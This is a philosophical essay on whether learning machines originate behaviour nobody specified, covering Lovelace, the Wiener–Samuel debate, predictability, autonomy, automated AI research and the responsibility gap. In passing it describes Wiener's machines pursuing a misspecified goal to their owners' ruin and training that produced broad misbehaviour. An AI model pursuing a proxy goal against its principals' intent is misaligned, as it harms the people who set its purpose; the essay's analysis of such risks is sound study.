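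Turing's remark that a teacher will often know little about what is happening inside a learning machine is relevant to Lovelace's phrase "know how to order". The researchers who trained AlphaZero knew how to order the training but not the style of play, which they could not have written down. Halpern replies that investigators are already working out what happens inside neural networks, and that once they succeed, people will see these systems as ordinary software. He may be right about how people will see them, but explaining a result after the run does not mean that anyone specified it beforehand.

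### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

The best-known dispute on this question took place in the journal *Science*. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected what he took to be the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. His main evidence was draughts programs that adjusted their strategy by reviewing past games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener found originality in their tactics, which could be quite unforeseen, and even in how they weighted different features of a position.

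He wrote that people may in principle be able to understand every part of any machine they build, but that understanding it might take as long as running it, or many years longer, and any warning would then come too late. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before anyone thinks to stop it. A machine that learned to fight wars by playing war games could win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said the danger came from people, calling it "essentially intellectual laziness".

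Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the most famous of the draughts programs, replied that September. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that a machine has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from these by rules the programmer specified.

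It sounds odd for the author of a program that could outplay him to say this. The program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum,

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

where each f measured some feature of the position, such as control of the centre. It compared the score of the current position with the score it found by looking ahead, and changed the weights to bring the two closer. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, replacing those that proved least useful. When he published the work in 1959, he described the right weights, and even whether each should be positive or negative, as unknown and unspecified. Some of the knowledge came from other people as well. The obituary *Arthur Samuel* mentions that draughts players have many volumes of annotated games, with the good moves marked, and that he made use of them.

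Samuel used the idea of subsidiary intentions to reconcile all this with his reply. He had put in the aim of winning, the list of features and the rule for changing the weights, and the program derived the weights from these. He accepted that later programs might change their own rules, or how they changed them, but insisted that people would still have to tell them how to begin. By this standard, "put in" covers everything that follows from what a person supplied, which is the second premise again. Samuel, the annotators and the course of the games had together determined the weights, but Samuel himself had said in 1959 that he did not specify them.

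He and Wiener therefore disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggests. Both accepted that a program could beat its author with play the author had not worked out. Samuel denied that this gave the machine a will, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks the machine wants something of its own. But the bottle factory could ruin its owner without having a will, so Samuel's reply does not address Wiener's worry that people may give a machine the wrong purpose and find out too late.

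Samuel also allowed for an exception. He thought that randomly connected networks of artificial neurons, trained by reward and punishment, might behave unpredictably and so be dangerous. But the largest that anyone could then build were closer to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain. If practical ones appeared, he wrote, people would have to examine them much more closely than he or Wiener had.

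Two decades later, Samuel was harsher about Wiener. His drafts of a commentary on Wiener's work (Samuel, 1981) describe an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, call the fears largely unjustified, and accuse Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings. He preferred a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener had said the danger came from machines embodying human stupidity, not from any independent will. In *Comments* (1984), on three other early papers, Samuel was milder and allowed that Wiener's warnings might have saved people from some of the troubles they described.

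### Why a determined outcome can be hard to predict

According to an essay reprinted in Creative Computing (1977), it is wrong to conclude that a programmer can accurately predict what a program will do. There are three reasons for this, which people often confuse.

One is a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It says that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on what a program computes, then no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, suppose a checker could always detect whether a program answers 1 to the input 11. For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q, ignores its output, and then behaves like the AND neuron. The new program answers 1 to 11 if and only if Q eventually stops, so we could use the checker to decide whether any program will stop.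 Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. His 1950 paper includes a similar case, the question of whether a given machine will ever answer "yes" to anything.

The theorem is narrower than people sometimes suggest:

- It concerns what a program computes. Someone can easily check how long its code is, or whether it finishes within a thousand steps.
- It rules out one method for all programs, but leaves open proofs about particular ones, such as the proof that the perceptron rule will succeed on AND.
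- It assumes unlimited memory. With finite memory, an observer could in principle follow a machine until it stopped or repeated itself. Turing put the number of possible states of the Manchester computer at about 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰, so this is seldom practical.

Most image classifiers do a fixed number of calculations for each picture, so Rice's theorem places no limit on predicting them. They are hard to predict because there are too many possible pictures to check, about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ for grey pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. The theorem also applies equally to learned programs and those that people write by hand.

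Chaos is a different obstacle. In a chaotic process, tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the result. Turing gave the example of an electron whose displacement by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He thought digital computers were free of this, since a small disturbance does not move a switch from off to on. That is right about the hardware, but the numbers inside a program can still behave chaotically. Take the rule

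x → 4x(1 − x)

and apply it repeatedly to a number between 0 and 1. A small error roughly doubles at each step, on average. Two starting values that differ by a billionth usually have nothing in common after about 30 steps, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. Someone who knows the starting value only approximately cannot predict the result, but someone who repeats the run with exactly the same value and the same rounding will get the same answer. The training runs that differed only in their seeds showed a similar sensitivity.

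Even perfect knowledge of the starting state may not help someone predict the outcome if the only known way to get it is to go through every step. Some processes have shortcuts. In Turing's puzzle, the answer has to be a square, which leaves only seven candidates to test, and 81 is the second. There is a better shortcut for the cellular automaton called Rule 90, in which a cell turns on when exactly one of its two neighbours was on. If the row starts with a single cell on, comparing about twenty pairs of binary digits gives the state of any cell after a million updates. Researchers have looked for a comparable shortcut for Rule 30, whose output looks random, for decades without success, so in practice they run the updates.

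A shortcut may exist even if nobody has found one. For a long time, nobody knew how to test whether a number is prime in a time guaranteed to grow no faster than a fixed power of its number of digits, without using random choices or an unproved assumption. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a way in 2002.

None of this prevents people from predicting averages. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the loss of language models with a formula of this kind:

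L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other symbols are constants estimated from smaller runs. Both exponents are roughly a third, so doubling the text reduces the last term by about a fifth. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It predicted some abilities less accurately. On one reasoning task, models had been getting worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

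Developers can often predict how well a system will perform on average while having little idea how it will behave in a particular kind of case. Similarly, an insurer can forecast how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. McCoy's 100 language models scored almost the same on ordinary examples, but very differently on sentences with the subject and object swapped.

### The Lovelace test

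If surprise is a poor test of origination, a better one might ask whether the designer can explain the result. Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed this in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). A machine passes if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output.
2. The output comes from a process that the machine can repeat, and not from a fluke of the hardware.
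3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it.

The second condition excludes accidents. The blog post *The Lovelace Test Responds* quotes the example of a factory robot that mistakenly attaches a spare tyre to a car's bumper. Even if the designers admire the result and build a new kind of car around it, nobody would say the robot originated the design.

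Critics focus on the third condition. The same post suggests that the test may be impossible to pass, since anyone able to build a machine could, with enough time, explain its output. The computer scientist Mark Riedl objects, according to R&D World, that the test has no clear or measurable parameters. In his replacement, Lovelace 2.0, a machine must create something, such as a story, that satisfies constraints a human evaluator sets. This test is easier to score, but it measures creative ability and doesn't address where the ideas came from.

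A more basic difficulty is that "explain" has two meanings. The developers of a language model can in principle list every multiplication that led to a sentence, and if that counts as an explanation, no digital system will ever pass. If an explanation must instead give reasons a person can follow, many present systems pass, including poor ones. An image classifier that mistakes a bus for an ostrich, for reasons nobody can find, would meet all three conditions. It would then fail as soon as researchers found the reason, although nothing in the machine had changed. The test therefore detects gaps in the designer's understanding, which are useful to know about but don't show that the system is original.

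Bringsjord does not think any machine has passed the test. In Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), he says a novel of the right sort would convince him. That standard depends on the quality of the work, which the three conditions do not mention.

### What machine-found mathematics shows

Lovelace's claim that the engine cannot anticipate mathematical truths is easier to test than her claim that it cannot originate anything. One early counterexample came from EQP, a program written by William McCune that did no learning. In 1996 it proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle since the 1930s.

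EQP confirmed a statement that people had already guessed. AlphaEvolve came closer to what Lovelace meant by "anticipating" when it found a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. No one had known the method, let alone specified it. It is a mathematical truth that the method always gives the right product, and anyone can check this by multiplying out the algebra.

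If Lovelace's claim covers what the engine could do with any program, these results refute it. Turing had already pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine. That includes a machine that finds proofs. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to expect this. Her claim was correct as a judgement of what people in 1843 knew how to order the engine to do.

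One possible defence is that the machines only drew out results already implicit in the axioms. But this is true of every theorem, so it would also imply that no human mathematician has ever discovered anything. A better defence, at least for AlphaEvolve, is that its language models had learned from a great deal of human mathematics, and so were working with what people "are already acquainted with". They probably did depend heavily on that mathematics, but nobody was acquainted with the method that uses 48 multiplications, and human mathematicians also learn from other people's work before adding to it.

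Her claim about originating holds up better. People posed both problems decades earlier, then built systems to work on problems of that kind and specified what would count as success. The run produced the proof or the method itself. If originating something includes deciding which questions are worth asking, these results are not evidence that a machine has originated anything. They also don't contradict Samuel's position, because a system can find a proof without having a will of its own.

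### People also start from what others gave them

Turing doubted that people could pass the standard the objection sets for machines. Nobody can be certain, he wrote, that their original work was not "simply the growth of the seed planted" in them by teaching. The argument about premises applies to people almost unchanged. A person's actions follow from genes, upbringing and circumstances, all of which other people or nature supplied at the start. If whoever supplies the premises supplies everything that follows, then Lovelace's notes were the work of her parents and tutors. Hardly anyone believes that, so most people already reject the second premise for human beings.

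Samuel anticipated this, and wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. But one can also hold that people's actions are fully determined and that people still originate things, because originating does not require starting from nothing. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, makes a similar point about norms. People develop new norms out of those they already have, and the romantic idea of a fresh start has misled many, including the French revolutionaries who thought they needed a new calendar.

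The comparison removes an argument against originality in machines but does not show that any machine is original. Delacroix sees an important difference in habit. Human habits are rooted in the body and in feeling, and breaking one can be painful or disorienting, which is part of why a new experience can change how a person sees the world. A program that revises its settings goes through nothing obviously similar. This is a reason to doubt that machines and people experience novelty in the same way, but a weaker reason to doubt that a machine can produce something new.

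The comparison is weakest on the question of what the makers specified. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a goddess, Diana, who assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom because she has worked out that the resulting man will perform a particular act thirty years later. She determines, foresees and chooses the act. Ordinary parents do none of this. They pass on genes that nobody designed, in a combination they did not select, and they cannot raise the same child twice.

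Developers fall between Diana and the parents. Turing compared building a learning machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and noted that an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it. Developers also choose the objective for a purpose, train several versions, and discard the ones they dislike. They may not foresee a behaviour before the first run, but they can observe it afterwards, and a copy of the same weights will behave in much the same way. If they release the system unchanged, they have chosen to keep a behaviour they did not specify when they wrote the program.

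## In what sense are learning systems not fully automatic?

There are two opposite reasons to deny that learning systems are fully automatic. The first is that an automatic system must run without anyone intervening, but developers do part of the work when they inspect a trained system and decide to keep it. The second is that an automatic system's rules must come from outside it, and learning systems form rules of their own.

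Governments mix up the same two conditions when they define autonomous weapons. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve official definitions. NATO calls a system automated if it follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome, and autonomous if its course of action may be unpredictable. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls a weapon autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A gun turret that fires at anything moving above a set speed would be automated under NATO's definition but autonomous under the Red Cross's.

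### Boden's three dimensions of autonomy

Boden starts from two intuitions that seem to conflict. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, explained an ant's winding path as a series of simple reactions to the ground in front of it. Such an ant seems to have little autonomy, because its surroundings control it. But many robot builders of the early 1990s thought that a robot carrying out a stored plan was a mere puppet, and that one reacting directly to its surroundings was more autonomous. Boden reconciles the two by grading the control of behaviour on three dimensions:

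- History: how far the system's past has shaped the inner mechanisms behind its responses, so that it does not simply react to its present surroundings.
- Self-generation: how far those mechanisms arose within the system, without a designer imposing them.
- Revision: how far the system can reflect on its directing mechanisms, or selectively modify them, to suit a particular problem or wider concerns.

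A system's behaviour can depend heavily on its history but be self-generated only to a small degree. If a museum's visitor counter locks the door at 500, its behaviour depends on its past, but somebody wrote the rule. The reverse is also possible, as in Boids, a flocking simulation Boden describes. Each simulated bird keeps a minimum distance from other objects, matches the average velocity of its neighbours, and moves towards their centre. The birds learn nothing and none of the three rules refers to a flock, yet the flock parts around an obstacle and closes up on the other side.

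The table applies the dimensions to a genetic algorithm, a trained network whose weights no longer change, and a present-day agent with memory. Such an agent is a language model inside a program that lets it save notes and read them in later sessions.

| | Genetic algorithm during a run | Trained network with frozen weights | Agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Strong: every generation descends from earlier survivors | Strong from training, but use leaves no lasting trace | Strong: saved notes affect later sessions |
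| Self-generation | The candidates; people supply the encoding, fitness function and operators | The weights; people supply the architecture and objective | The notes, in addition to the trained weights |
| Revision | Selection replaces weak candidates, without reflection | None that outlasts the current input | It can correct and delete its notes, but usually not change its weights |

Evolved robots are a good example of self-generation. Boden reports that in the simulations by Cliff and colleagues, the experimenters might start a robot with both eyes and whiskers. If the task did not require whiskers, evolution could disconnect them and give their part of the network to the eyes.

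Revision is the hardest dimension to judge. Boden calls genetic algorithms self-modifying programs, but adds that their mutation and selection imitate biological evolution, not conscious reflection. Many people consider conscious reflection the core of human autonomy. Boden accepts that view only for the sake of argument, because there is evidence that conscious thought controls less of people's behaviour than they suppose.

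In 1993 she also thought that neural networks could do little to explain deliberation, because conscious thought seemed to need a step-by-step process, which older symbolic programs modelled better. That assessment is now out of date, since current language models are neural networks that can write out a chain of reasoning, find a mistake in it and change course. This is far more revision than any network could manage in 1993, whether or not it involves consciousness.

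Most of that revision disappears when the conversation ends, but memory can preserve some of it. Suppose a coding agent finds that a project's tests fail unless a database is running. It writes this down, and in the next session it starts the database first. The note now works as a rule that no person wrote, and the agent can delete it if it turns out to be wrong. The agent's network has not changed. So the same frozen weights can belong to a system with almost no capacity for revision or to one with a fair amount, depending on whether the system includes the notes.

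### Adaptability and the level of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set three conditions for being an agent at all. A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its state without a direct stimulus. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. They judge all three at a level of abstraction, the set of features an observer takes into account.

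Their example is MENACE, a machine for learning noughts and crosses that the computer scientist Donald Michie built from matchboxes in the early 1960s. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face. Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a possible move. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position and draws a bead at random. After a loss, the operator removes the beads drawn. After a draw, the operator adds one extra bead of the colour played to each box used, and after a win, three.

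Suppose the opening box holds four beads for each of three possible first moves. The chance of starting in the centre is 4/12, or 33 percent. If MENACE starts there and wins, the chance rises to 7/15, or 47 percent. If it loses, the chance falls to 3/11, or 27 percent. Whether MENACE counts as adaptable depends on what the observer can see:

| What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
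|---|---|---|---|
| The moves in one game | Yes | Yes | No |
| The moves in a long series of games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The boxes, the beads and the instructions | Yes | Yes | No |

MENACE's way of choosing a move visibly changes over many games, though a single game is too short to show any learning. Someone who can see inside the boxes knows that the rule was always to draw a bead at random, and that only the number of beads has changed. At that level of abstraction MENACE is not adaptable, so it is not an agent by Floridi and Sanders's criteria.

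Oddly, this means that a company that sells a learning program could turn it from an agent into a non-agent, for anyone who reads the code, by publishing the code. Floridi and Sanders accept that whether a program counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction, but they deny that all levels are equally good, because observers can compare them by how well each serves a purpose.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, reply that the designer's view matters as well as the user's. They imagine a table that controls an agent's behaviour. If the agent cannot modify the table, the designer can see a difference from human beings that a user might miss. They argue that the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility even if the agent can modify the table completely.

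The designer's view does not settle whether MENACE "really" adapts, though. As with Kampis's cell, human learning described at the level of physical laws would also be a change of state under fixed rules, so the fact that adaptability disappears at that level cannot by itself distinguish machines from people.

A lower-level description is more useful for some systems than for others. Counting the beads in MENACE's boxes gives the exact odds of its next move, so the description in terms of boxes is better for prediction. With a large language model, even someone who has every weight usually has to run the model to find out what it will do. For most purposes, a description of what the model has learned is more informative than a list of its weights.

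### Purposes that come from outside

MENACE formed its own habits of play, but Michie chose the game and the rewards. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) argue in *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour* that this rules out autonomy in the strong sense. If a designer set a robot's goals, those goals are extrinsic to the robot, however well it adapts. A living thing is different, in their view, because its own activity keeps it in existence. For example, a cell's metabolism builds the parts that carry it out, and without metabolism the cell falls apart.

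The researchers tested an obvious way round the objection by letting a system choose its own goal. Their simulated agent moved left and right beneath falling shapes. Evolution produced agents that caught circles when an external signal was 0 and diamonds when it was 1, and the best succeeded more than 85 percent of the time. They then replaced the external signal with a small internal circuit, which oscillated until a shape came into view, then settled at a high or low value depending on where it was in its cycle. The agent now caught some circles and avoided others, so an observer might have called it capricious.

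Di Paolo and Iizuka deny that this agent sets its own goals, because the circuit could give its orders by remote control from another room without changing the behaviour. An internal source of instructions is therefore not enough. But one could also imagine moving part of a brain to another room with its connections intact, so location cannot be what matters. Their stronger argument is that the parts of a living system depend on one another for their existence, whereas the circuit and the rest of the agent do not.

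Di Paolo and Iizuka prefer a model in which the choice comes from the dynamics of the whole robot. The robot can approach either of two kinds of light, and its neurons have a range of stable activity for each kind. Its connections change only when their activity leaves these ranges. Once stable, the robot should keep to one kind of light until a disturbance starts the changes again. Di Paolo and Iizuka do not claim that this robot is fully autonomous, and its designers still chose the lights and the ranges.

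Some critics may object that a learning system's purposes came from someone else. One answer is Delacroix's point that people build their norms out of existing ones, which Delacroix compares with computers that learn from their environment through rewards. Nobody chose to feel hunger or fear either, so an outside origin does not disqualify a purpose.

That answer does not refute Di Paolo and Iizuka's main point. A person who stops eating dies, but a chess program that loses every game continues to exist as before. Programs in Ray's Tierra come closer to living things, since a line of programs that failed to copy itself died out. But the computer kept each program in memory until it was deleted, whatever the program did.

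Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, raises a different objection, that computers do not grasp the meaning of the data they process. Whether it is wrong to push an old lady off the pavement depends on whether a reckless skater is coming, whether she has asked for a push, and any number of other facts. Stahl argues that no algorithm can settle in advance which facts are relevant, and that people can tell because they share a social world. He mentions Kant's idea of autonomy, which means following laws one gives oneself, but sets it aside because it is almost as hard to apply to people as to computers.

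Stahl expected computers to fail a "Moral Turing Test", in which a judge discusses morality with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He limited this prediction to the computers of the time, and thought a machine that could pass the ordinary Turing test could probably pass the moral one too. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when the model was told to adopt a persona. This weakens Stahl's prediction, though a five-minute conversation is not a demanding test of whether a machine understands a moral situation.

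Both objections are strongest against claims that learning systems choose their own goals or understand what they are doing. The claim that they are more than automatic requires only that the run produced rules which now direct the system's behaviour, and a system can produce such rules while pursuing a goal someone else set.

### The work that people keep doing

Karl Sims's evolved pictures are the clearest example of a learning system that is not fully automatic, because a person chooses the parents. Boden reports that Sims could have supplied automatic selection rules but had not, partly because aesthetic criteria are hard to define and partly because he wanted people and computers to make pictures together.

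The person contributes very little information. Each screen offers 20 single images and 190 pairs, so a choice conveys at most log₂ 210, or about 7.7 bits. Without those choices, however, the pictures would change at random. The person can also guide the process without understanding it. Sims could look up the formula behind any image, but often could not say why the image looked as it did or how to change the formula to get a particular effect.

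People also intervene when an automatic scoring rule fails to produce the desired behaviour. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe an experiment by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey (2002), who wanted to evolve a robot that could learn from a landmark while searching for a goal it could not see from a distance. A light stood next to the goal in half the cases and far from it in the other half. A robot that went to the light on its first trial could learn which case it was in and use this on later trials.

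When the fitness function counted only how often the robot found the goal after the first trial, the robots did not evolve the ability to learn. They settled on a fixed habit, such as always going left, and succeeded half the time. Averaged over all cases, the light did not indicate where the goal was, so the robots evolved to ignore it. The researchers worked this out and added a temporary reward for approaching the light. Robots then evolved that always went to the light first, which made it possible for later robots to evolve to use the connection between the light and the goal. After the researchers removed the extra reward, robots evolved that could learn. Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude that more sophisticated behaviour may need more intervention from designers.

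Much of the human work on neural networks goes into the data. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described training GPT-3 to follow instructions, using about 40 contractors who wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. Any two contractors agreed on which output was better only about 73 percent of the time, so someone had to decide whose judgements to use and how to instruct the people making them. In a 2021 study of AI in areas such as health and farming, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 practitioners in India, Africa and the United States. Of these, 92 percent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with the data causes trouble much later.

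Tuning is less visible, because the finished system rarely shows how much was done. It involves choosing hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that ordinary training does not adjust. In 2017 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom tuned several language model designs with the same automatic procedure. An older standard design, the LSTM, then did better than newer ones that had seemed to surpass it. Some of the progress credited to new architectures had evidently come from differences in tuning.

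Large training runs also break down. When Meta trained its language model OPT-175B, which it released in 2022, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. When the loss shot up and did not recover, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy of the weights, lowered the learning rate and resumed training. The published weights therefore depend partly on decisions that people made during the run.

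### How much of this work has become automatic

Computers have taken over a good deal of the tuning. The simplest method tries settings at random. If each trial has a 5 percent chance of landing among the best 5 percent of settings, the chance that at least one of 60 trials does so is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

In 2017 Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced population-based training, which trains many networks at the same time. Every so often it replaces the weights and settings of a poorly performing network with those of a better one, then changes the settings slightly at random. This is close to a genetic algorithm that tunes neural networks. People still choose which settings may vary and within what range, and they decide what counts as better performance.

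Repair has also become more automatic. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model. Software handled all but three without significant manual intervention. Language models now do some of the labelling that people used to do, by grading other models' answers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how much its coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) adds OpenAI's warning that some of the rise may reflect changes in which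 tasks researchers choose to delegate.

Agents' success varies greatly with the kind of work. They completed 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35 percent of those to launch one and 25 percent of those to write inference code, which runs finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, they did better at communication (69 percent) and analysis (58 percent) than at building research infrastructure (43 percent). Someone still has to check work that looks finished, because it can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

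Completing a project is also much harder than completing a task. Suppose a project needs five tasks in a row, each with a 46 percent chance of success, and the failures are independent. Agents would complete all five without help only about 2 percent of the time. This is only an illustration, since real failures are not independent and agents can try again, but it shows how people can remain necessary to a project even when agents do nearly half of its tasks alone. Benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on benchmarks predicted.

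People still supply much of the direction. According to TechRadar, OpenAI says human researchers provide essential direction, supervision and judgement throughout development. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited all the ideas they named to people. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

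### Two separate questions

Whether a system forms its own rules and whether people attend to it are independent questions, since all four combinations exist:

| | Runs unattended | People intervene as it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Works by given rules | A payroll program | A payroll program that stops for a clerk to approve unusual payments |
| Forms its own rules | AlphaZero training by playing itself | Sims's program for breeding pictures |

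Whether a program needs people to run it is a separate question from whether a programmer wrote its rules. If Sims had written an automatic rule for choosing parents, his program would have run unattended and still produced formulas that nobody wrote. If the payroll office dismisses its clerk, the rules are still the ones the programmer wrote. OpenAI's rise from 23 to 46 percent is evidence that people do less of the work, but not about whether the agents form their own rules.

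A person intervenes, in the sense used here, by supplying judgement. MENACE could not make a move without a person to handle the beads, but the instructions determined everything that person did, so a simple machine could have done the job. Someone who chooses a picture or diagnoses a failed run does intervene, because no instructions determine the result.

The claim about human work needs a stated period of time, just as the claim about self-made rules needs a level of description. The AND neuron's run was automatic, but the whole project was not, because somebody had to type the table and check the result. If all work before the start counts as intervention, no machine is automatic, not even a clock, and the argument is not specific to learning. A more informative question is what people do during a run or, if the claim is about a whole project, between runs.

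Each claim can then be tested. To test whether a system formed its own rules, a researcher can reset whatever the run changed and see whether the behaviour stays the same. If it does, the run contributed nothing to that behaviour. Resetting the AND neuron's weights and bias to zero makes it fire for every input, so the run did contribute. The claim also fails if people supplied the rules. In the Weasel program, the programmer supplied the final phrase at the start. The AND neuron is a mixed case because people supplied its four answers but not its weights.

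One can test whether a system depends on continuing human work by keeping people out once the process has started and comparing the results. If the results are just as good, the system does not need that work. The search of the ten-junction maze does not need it, and nothing in Silver and colleagues' account suggests that AlphaZero needed anyone's judgement during its nine hours of chess training. The landmark robots did need it, since they did not learn until the researchers changed the reward. Showing that AI research as a whole does not need continuing human work would take agents that choose worthwhile projects and finish them reliably, with nobody correcting their work.

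## Who is responsible for, or the author of, behaviour that nobody specified?

If a learning system does harm by following a rule that it formed during a run, its makers can truthfully say that they neither wrote the rule nor knew about it. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that some harms of this kind leave nobody whom others can fairly blame. The argument has four steps:

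1. People can fairly hold someone responsible only for what that person controls. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. A manufacturer normally passes control to the operator through the instructions, which describe what the machine will do. If someone burns down their house with an ordinary candle, the responsibility is theirs. If the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's, because exploding is not something candles normally do.
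3. A machine that goes on learning in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible for everything it does.

Matthias argues that society must either give up machines that learn, which he considers unrealistic, or live with a "responsibility gap". In one of his examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. In another, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, and it runs into a child.

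The argument depends on how much a person must be able to predict. For Matthias, a forecast of average performance is not enough, because a statistic, such as 97 percent of lifts running close to their best, does not rule out errors. But people blame each other for taking risks even when the person taking the risk could not know exactly when harm would occur. A drunk driver, for example, cannot predict which journey will end in a crash. Similarly, the makers of the robot dog could foresee that it might run into a child, even if they did not foresee the gallop.

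The argument is stronger for kinds of harm that nobody had thought of. A company that discovered by accident in 2024 that training on insecure code can cause much broader misbehaviour would have had a good excuse, but a company that repeated the training today would not, because the result is now well known.

### The order in which programmers lose control

Matthias describes programmers as gradually changing from coders, who write every statement, into creators of "software organisms". The table follows his order.

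| Technique | What the programmer loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic systems, such as expert systems | Control over the order in which the program carries out its steps | Every stored fact and rule is readable and correctable |
| Neural networks | A readable record of what the system has learned | The architecture, and the meaning of the inputs and outputs |
| Reinforcement learning in use | A finished training phase, since the system must keep exploring and making errors | Sometimes a proof that performance will approach an optimum |
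| Genetic programming | The writing of the program | Nothing, according to Matthias |
| Autonomous agents | A view of the place where the system acts | A chance to intervene, possibly too late |

Matthias says that the programmer of an ordinary genetic algorithm at least defines the alphabet of the solutions and the meaning of its symbols. In genetic programming, which evolves whole programs, the programmer "loses even this minimal amount of control".

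Matthias is wrong about what control the user of genetic programming loses. The user must still choose the terminals and functions, which are an alphabet, and supply the fitness measure. The user does give up control over the length and shape of the answer, which is a substantial loss.

Genetic programming also does well by the standard he applies to expert systems, that people can inspect and correct what is stored. Anyone who knows algebra can read an evolved formula such as (Y + 0.314Z) + X − 0.789 and change the last number. Long evolved programs can be very hard to follow, but a short one is easier to check than a network with thousands of weights.

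The list therefore combines several kinds of control, and one can decline without the others. An agent on Mars may be out of its maker's sight and still follow rules that a person wrote in full. These differences affect what careful makers ought to do. They can test a network with fixed weights before releasing it, even if they cannot read it. If a system keeps learning after release, they also need to monitor it and be able to stop it.

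### The decision to release a machine

Somebody usually decides whether to release a machine, even if nobody controls what it does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that others can legitimately blame a manager for the results of putting a car on public roads if the manager knows that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. They think the same of a military commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon that kills civilians. They are less sure about developers, who have less power over such decisions.

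Matthias partly anticipates this reply. He accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate matter, since there may have been no safe alternative. That excuse is more convincing for a vehicle on Mars than for a lift, because lifts with fixed rules had worked for decades.

Another of Matthias's examples shows how much designers can decide without controlling individual results. The designers of a program for diagnosing lung cancer made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. They chose which kind of error would be more common, but not which healthy patients would get a false alarm. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly blame them. He is probably right, but because their choice was defensible, not because they had no control.

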